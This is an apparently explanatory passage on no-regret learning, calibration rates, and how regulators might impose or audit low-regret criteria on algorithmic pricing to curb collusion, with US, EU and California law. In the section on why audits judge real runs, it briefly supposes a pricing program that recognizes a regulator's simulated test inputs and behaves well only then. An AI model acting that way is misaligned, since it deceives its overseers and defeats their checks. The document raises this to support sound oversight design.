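Buzaglo and colleagues study games in which only a small, unknown set of $r$ actions is relevant. They are motivated by debate between language models, where most strings of text are not arguments. Their algorithm starts with one candidate action and repeatedly adds the best replacements for its current candidates. An irrelevant action is never the best replacement, because every relevant action has a higher payoff in every round. The algorithm then minimizes swap regret over the candidates alone, which gives a bound of order $\sqrt{T r^3\log r}$. A second component keeps external regret at order $\sqrt{T\log N}$ even if no such set exists.

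With ten relevant actions among a million, and ignoring constants, this means about 900,000 rounds instead of 5.5 billion. The computation per round does not depend on $N$, but only because the algorithm assumes access to a procedure that finds the best action for any given history. Finding the best action is easy when the actions are prices, but it may be most of the difficulty when they are arguments written by a language model.

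### How fast forecasts become calibrated

For a single event over $T$ rounds, the classical method restricts forecasts to a grid of $m$ values. Rounding adds an error of up to about $T/m$, and random variation within the $m$ groups adds about $\sqrt{mT}$. These errors are about equal when $m \approx T^{1/3}$, so the total calibration error is of order $T^{2/3}$.

The best known rate for calibration error was $T^{2/3}$ for more than two decades, until Dagan and others improved it by an unspecified amount in work that appeared in 2025. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) gives the first explicit exponent below 2/3, with an error of order $T^{0.662942288}$. The best lower bound is $T^{0.54389}$, up from $T^{0.528}$.

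The improvement comes from cancelling old errors. If a forecaster has said 40% in many rounds where the true probability was slightly lower, saying 40% again in a later round where it is 60% reduces the accumulated error. A board game models how much error can be cancelled. One player points to an empty cell in a row. The other may first remove minus signs to the left of that cell and plus signs to the right, then must put a plus or a minus in it. Each sign left at the end represents an error that the forecaster could not cancel.

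Dai and Fishelson give a strategy that leaves at most about $n^{0.008}\,t^{0.957}$ signs on a board with $n$ cells after $t$ rounds. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are these two exponents and $\theta = 1-\alpha-\beta$, the exponent for calibration is

$$\frac{2+\theta}{3+2\theta},$$

which is below 2/3 whenever $\theta$ is positive.

Their proof, like Hart's proof that calibration is possible, relies on the minimax theorem and provides no efficient algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm that also improves on $T^{2/3}$, but by a smaller, unspecified amount. The algorithm takes on the order of $T^{7/2}\log T$ steps in total, or about $6\times10^{14}$ for 8,000 rounds.

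Ignoring constants, an average error of 0.05 takes 8,000 rounds at the classical rate and 7,200 at the new one. The practical gain so far is small, but the lower bound, about 710 rounds, leaves room for a much larger one. Decision-makers may not need a faster calibration rate, because Hu and Wu's measure, the largest swap regret of any decision-maker with bounded payoffs, can be kept to order $\sqrt T\log T$, which is below the lower bound for ordinary calibration.

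With many possible outcomes, grid methods need $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$ rounds, where $d$ is now the number of outcomes. A 2025 algorithm by Peng and the more general one by Fishelson and colleagues reduced this to $d$ raised to a power of about $1/\varepsilon^2$. In October 2026, Fishelson and Mohri reduced it to $d^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$. They obtained the same rate for forecasting $d$ separate events at once, such as whether each of $d$ rivals will cut its price. For that problem, no earlier method had a number of rounds polynomial in $d$ at a fixed accuracy.

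If all the hidden constants in the exponents were 1, the newest method would need fewer rounds than a grid once $d$ exceeded $1/\varepsilon$. For a seller forecasting which of 15 prices its rival will charge, with an error of 0.05, $d$ is 15 and $1/\varepsilon$ is 20, so a grid would need about $3\times10^{19}$ rounds and the newest method about $3\times10^{23}$.

The lower bound that Fishelson and colleagues derived from swap regret is $\exp(c \cdot \min(d^{1/14}, \varepsilon^{-1/6}))$, where $c$ is a constant. This bound is nearly trivial at 15 outcomes, so a much faster method for a small price grid may still exist. For now, a seller that wants a swap-regret guarantee should minimize swap regret directly, which takes 65,000 rounds with 15 prices.

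### The criteria side by side

The round counts in the table leave out constants. The last column assumes that every player meets the criterion and, for calibration, also plays best replies to its forecasts.

| Criterion | Rounds for an average of $\varepsilon$ | Work per round | What play approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| External regret | $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ | $N$ | Coarse correlated equilibria |
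| External regret, own payoff only | $N\log N/\varepsilon^2$ | $N$ | Coarse correlated equilibria |
| Avoiding dominated actions | No general limit; can be exponential in $N$ | $N$ with multiplicative weights | Actions that survive iterated elimination |
| Proximal regret, by gradient steps | $1/\varepsilon^2$, times the squared size of the action set and of the slopes | One slope and one projection | Proximal correlated equilibria |
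| Swap regret, Blum–Mansour | $N\log N/\varepsilon^2$ | At least $N^2$ | Correlated equilibria |
| Swap regret, own payoff only | $N^2\log N/\varepsilon^2$ | Polynomial in $N$ | Correlated equilibria |
| Swap regret, TreeSwap | $(\log N/\varepsilon^2)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ | $N$ on average | Correlated equilibria |
| Swap regret with $r$ relevant actions | $r^3\log r/\varepsilon^2$ | Independent of $N$, given a search procedure | Correlated equilibria |
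| Linear swap regret in $d$ dimensions | $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Polynomial in $d$, after preprocessing | Linear correlated equilibria |
| Calibration for one event | $1/\varepsilon^{3}$; best possible exponent between 2.19 and 2.97 | Polynomial in the number of grid values | Correlated equilibria |
| Calibration for $d$ outcomes | $d^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ | A weighted average of past outcomes and a random draw | Correlated equilibria |

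## Imposing and checking a criterion from outside

A regulator cannot retrain a seller's pricing program and learns little from reading the weights of a large network. But it could require the seller to pass its prices through a second program that keeps regret low, or to store records that let an auditor estimate regret.

### A wrapper around any pricing program

Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, propose the first approach and call the second program a "pricing wrapper". In each round, the seller's own program recommends a price, using whatever data it has. The wrapper receives this recommendation, along with past recommendations, prices, costs and profits, but not the program's code or other data. It then sets the price buyers see.

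The wrapper has to keep two kinds of regret low. Take all the rounds in which the seller had a certain cost and charged a certain price. Neither of these changes should have earned noticeably more in those rounds:

- charging some other fixed price;
- charging whatever the program recommended.

With 15 prices, this gives 225 conditions for each cost level. Known algorithms can meet them all in the long run, even if the seller observes only its own profit.

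The condition on recommendations lets a program with better information keep its advantage. Suppose a hotel's program identifies busy days and recommends a higher price for them. The wrapper can't identify busy days itself, but it mostly follows the recommendations because they turn out to earn more than any fixed price.

The condition on fixed prices deals with collusion. Suppose the program always recommends 1.78 in the logit market, and the rival charges 1.78 too. The wrapper's experiments show that a lower price earns more per round, so the wrapper stops charging 1.78. If every seller uses a wrapper, play approaches a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game, whatever the programs inside recommend.

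Chassang and Ortner leave open how long this would take in a realistic market. A harder problem is that firms can have legitimate reasons to look beyond the current round, and a wrapper would override pricing based on those reasons. For example, a manufacturer whose costs fall with experience may price low to gain sales, and a factory with a backlog may price high to slow down orders.

The wrapper could instead count the future value of a sale, but a seller that is free to define this value can build a price war into it. For example, a firm that says it values market share might keep its price high until a rival takes customers, then cut it. Chassang and Ortner suggest limiting the future values that firms may claim, but do not settle on a general rule.

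The regulator also has to make sure that the seller enters its true cost and charges the wrapper's price. Auditing the record doesn't require installing anything, but the regulator still has to verify the seller's cost.

### Estimating regret from a seller's records

In 2024, Hartline and colleagues proposed an audit that defines a seller as not colluding if it approximately best responds to its market. They measure how far a seller falls short of this by its swap regret per round, which they call "calibrated regret". A seller that merely has a bad algorithm would also fail the audit, but they accept this because good algorithms are easy to obtain.

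In every round, the seller records the probability its program assigned to each price, the price it drew, and the quantity it sold. The auditor needs neither the rivals' prices nor a model of demand. The seller must draw its prices from the stated probabilities, and it can prove that it did so with standard cryptography.

The auditor must then estimate what the other prices would have sold. Like Exp3, it divides the result at the posted price by the probability of that price and records zero for the others. But it does this with sales instead of profits, because it does not know the seller's cost $c$. Let $\pi^t(p)$ be the probability of price $p$ in round $t$, and $\hat x^t(p)$ the estimated sales at that price. The estimated regret is

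$$\hat R(c) = \sum_p \max_q \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T \pi^t(p)\,\big[(q-c)\,\hat x^t(q) - (p-c)\,\hat x^t(p)\big].$$

The auditor sets a range of possible costs and uses the one that makes $\hat R(c)$ smallest. This is easy to compute because the estimated gain from each replacement is a linear function of $c$. Because this choice favors the seller, a seller that passes is only "plausibly" non-collusive.

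Finally, the auditor adds a margin $m$ for sampling error and passes the seller if $\hat R(c) + m$ is at most $2r$, where $r$ is the target regret. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most $r$ will probably pass, and one whose true regret is at least $2r$ at every cost in the range will probably fail. These guarantees don't cover sellers in between.

### How much data the audit needs

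Hartline gives the number of rounds as being of order

$$\Big(\frac{k\,\bar p}{\alpha\, r}\Big)^2 \log\frac{k}{\delta},$$

where $k$ is the number of prices, $\bar p$ the highest price, $\alpha$ the smallest probability with which the seller charges any price, $r$ the target regret, and $\delta$ the permitted probability of a wrong verdict. For 15 prices, a highest price of 1, $\alpha = 0.01$, $r = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the fraction is 30,000. Its square is 900 million, and the logarithm is 5.7, so the result is about 5.1 billion rounds.

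The constants make this worse. The 2024 theorem as printed requires 17 billion rounds, but its proof needs four times as many. The margin that the audit adds is

$$m = k\,\bar p\,\Big(\frac1\alpha + 1\Big)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2k^2/\delta)}{T}},$$

and the guarantee for a competitive seller holds only once $m$ is at most $r/2$. Even a seller with an estimated regret of zero cannot pass until $m$ has fallen to $2r$. The last column of the table assumes a shop with a million customers a day that draws a separate price for each of them.

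| | Rounds | At one price every 15 minutes | At a million prices a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest possible pass | 4.2 billion | 119,000 years | 11 years |
| Formula without constants | 5.1 billion | 146,000 years | 14 years |
| Guarantee for a competitive seller | 67 billion | 1.9 million years | 183 years |

In its present form, the audit is therefore useless for hotels, petrol stations and most shops. Hartline and colleagues recommend it for online markets with very frequent transactions, but even for a seller with a billion rounds a day, it would take more than two months.

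A target of 0.05 is also too loose. It is now a share of the highest price, whereas the earlier limit of 0.05 was a share of the largest possible profit. The Q-learning sellers at 1.78 would pass, because they forgo 0.032 a round, which is 1.7% of their market's highest price of about 1.92. Even if the auditor knew their cost, it would have to lower $r$ to 0.016 in that market's units to be sure of failing them. The guarantee would then require about 2.4 trillion rounds.

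Much of this data may be unnecessary. The margin allows for an error of up to $1/\alpha + 1 = 101$ in every round, but such errors are rare, because the seller charges an unlikely price in only one round out of 100. The standard deviation of the error is about 10. A margin based on the variance would need roughly a hundredth of the data, or about 650 million rounds instead of 67 billion. The shop with a million customers a day would collect that in under two years, but a seller that changes its price every 15 minutes would still take far too long.

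The seller also has to experiment. To give each of 15 prices a probability of at least 1%, Hartline and colleagues have the program choose a price uniformly at random in 15% of rounds. In the worst case, this adds 0.15 to the seller's regret, three times the target, so even an otherwise perfect seller would fail. The loss is usually much smaller, about 3% of profit in the standard logit market with prices from 1.47 to 1.92 and a rival at 1.47. Charging the unusual prices less often would reduce this loss but require even more data, since halving $\alpha$ roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed.

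### Prices the seller never tries

The original audit cannot handle a seller that never charges some of the prices, perhaps because it always charges 2.99 instead of 3.00. In 2025, Hartline and colleagues changed the audit to assume the worst about such prices. Sales do not rise with price, so an untried price can sell at most as much as the nearest lower price the seller tried. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought. Regret calculated this way is called pessimistic regret.

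For the seller that avoids 3.00, the assumption adds at most one cent per sale. It adds much more for a seller that hardly experiments. In the earlier example with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and buyers' values distributed uniformly, suppose seller 2 charges 0.65. Seller 1 always charges 0.50, which is its best reply on a grid with steps of 0.05. It sells to 43.9% of buyers and earns 0.176 a round. The auditor has to assume that seller 1 would have sold just as much at 0.95 and earned 0.373, so its pessimistic regret is almost 0.2. To pass, seller 1 would sometimes have to charge higher prices and show that it sells less at them.

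Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can be more lenient than this and still reliably catch sellers whose regret does not vanish. The number of rounds follows the same formula, except that $\alpha$ now refers only to the prices in use. The auditor can also estimate the probabilities from the posted prices if the program changes those probabilities slowly, but nobody has yet designed a test for that condition.

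The seller that always charges 0.50 shows that a competitive firm can fail the regret audit. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) study "safe" tests, which competitive firms pass with a probability approaching one in any economic environment. They prove that screening with such tests creates no new collusive equilibria. A cartel could exploit an unsafe test, because if cutting prices made a firm more likely to fail, the penalty for failing would help keep prices high. The regret audit is safe only if sellers experiment.

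### Colluding sellers that look expensive

Giving the seller the benefit of the doubt about its cost creates a loophole. Hartline and colleagues ran 100 simulations of the same market, each lasting a million rounds, with two Q-learning programs that knew their true costs but had no memory of past prices. In most runs, the programs settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the best equilibrium for the sellers. The table shows what seller 1 would earn from each price against a rival at 0.65.

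| Price of seller 1 | Profit if its cost is 0.10 | Profit if its cost is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | **0.176** | 0.110 |
| 0.55 | 0.175 | 0.117 |
| 0.60 | 0.169 | **0.119** |
| 0.65 | 0.159 | 0.116 |

A price of 0.60 is too high for a seller with a cost of 0.10 but exactly right for one with a cost of 0.25. In the simulation, seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, seller 1 fails the audit if the auditor knows its cost and passes if the auditor permits costs up to 0.30.

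This comparison leaves out the margin for sampling error. With 19 prices and so little experimentation, the margin after a million rounds would be about 150, so the full audit would have failed every run at every cost. But the loophole would remain even with unlimited data, because the true regret, apart from the loss due to experiments, also falls almost to zero near a cost of 0.25.

The remedy is to narrow the range by investigating actual production costs. Companies that supply pricing software could also be required to record the costs their customers enter. Both measures require the knowledge of individual markets that the audit was supposed to make unnecessary. A seller can also deliberately enter a false cost, but Hartline and colleagues regard this as an old problem of competition policy, not one that algorithms created.

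### Why the audit judges a run of play

The audit estimates the regret of one run, not the expected regret of the algorithm that produced it. Suppose a seller secretly tosses a coin before the first round. On heads, the seller runs a program with a regret of 0.10 per round, and on tails, one with no regret. The combined algorithm has an expected regret of 0.05 per round, but any record, however long, shows a regret of either 0.10 or zero. Hartline and colleagues use this example to prove that no auditor can reliably estimate the algorithm's regret from the record. The seller passes the audit if the coin lands on tails, even if the auditor knows about the coin.

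A pass covers only the rounds in the record, so a regulator would have to keep auditing. The advantage is that the record comes from real sales. Volkswagen's cars had low emissions in the laboratory because their software recognized the test, and a pricing program could likewise recognize a regulator's simulated inputs and behave well only on those. But to pass an audit of its actual prices, the program has to give up the profit from collusion.

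Examining a program's strategy directly could require much less data. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, assume that the auditor can query frozen pricing programs for what they would charge after any pair of prices. The results form a graph with an arrow from each pair of prices to the pair that would follow it. A version of the logit market with three prices has nine pairs. In one competitive equilibrium, all nine lead straight to the competitive pair. In a collusive one, seven lead first to the lowest prices and only from there back to the high ones, so the punishment appears in the graph as a bottleneck.

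Across 1,800 pairs of trained Q-learning programs, three measures of this structure correlated with how collusive the profits were, at 0.57 to 0.67 in absolute value. These correlations are too weak to convict anyone. The method also misses threats to keep prices low forever, and 27 of the 28 equilibria it classifies as competitive in the three-price market contain such a threat. The auditor needs no information about costs or demand, but does need every seller's program, with its learning switched off. A language model that writes itself notes would have far too many states to map.

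### What the law requires now

Neither US nor EU law requires a pricing program to have low regret. Under recent US case law, sellers violate the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, only if they have an agreement, and courts usually look for evidence of communication. The Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, accordingly alleges that landlords used the software to share confidential data. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, but firms that independently adapt to one another's prices do not violate it.

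Newer US rules mostly target shared software. The California Legislature's *AB 325*, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing another business into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. An algorithm is common if it has at least two users and uses competitors' data, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. The law also makes it easier to sue, because a complaint no longer has to include facts suggesting that the sellers did not act independently. New York has a narrower law that deals with residential property, according to the Daily Journal's *AB 325 and SB 763*.

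Two sellers that each develop their own Q-learning program and end up at 1.78 appear to break none of these laws. Even if they bought the same program from one supplier, a California court would still need evidence of a conspiracy or coercion.

US courts have been reluctant to go further partly because they saw no workable remedy. In a 1988 case that Hartline and colleagues quote, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how anyone could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". A limit on swap regret would be such an order for a pricing program, because regret is calculated with rivals' prices held fixed. A wrapper could carry out the order, but with the present audit a court could rarely check whether the seller had complied.
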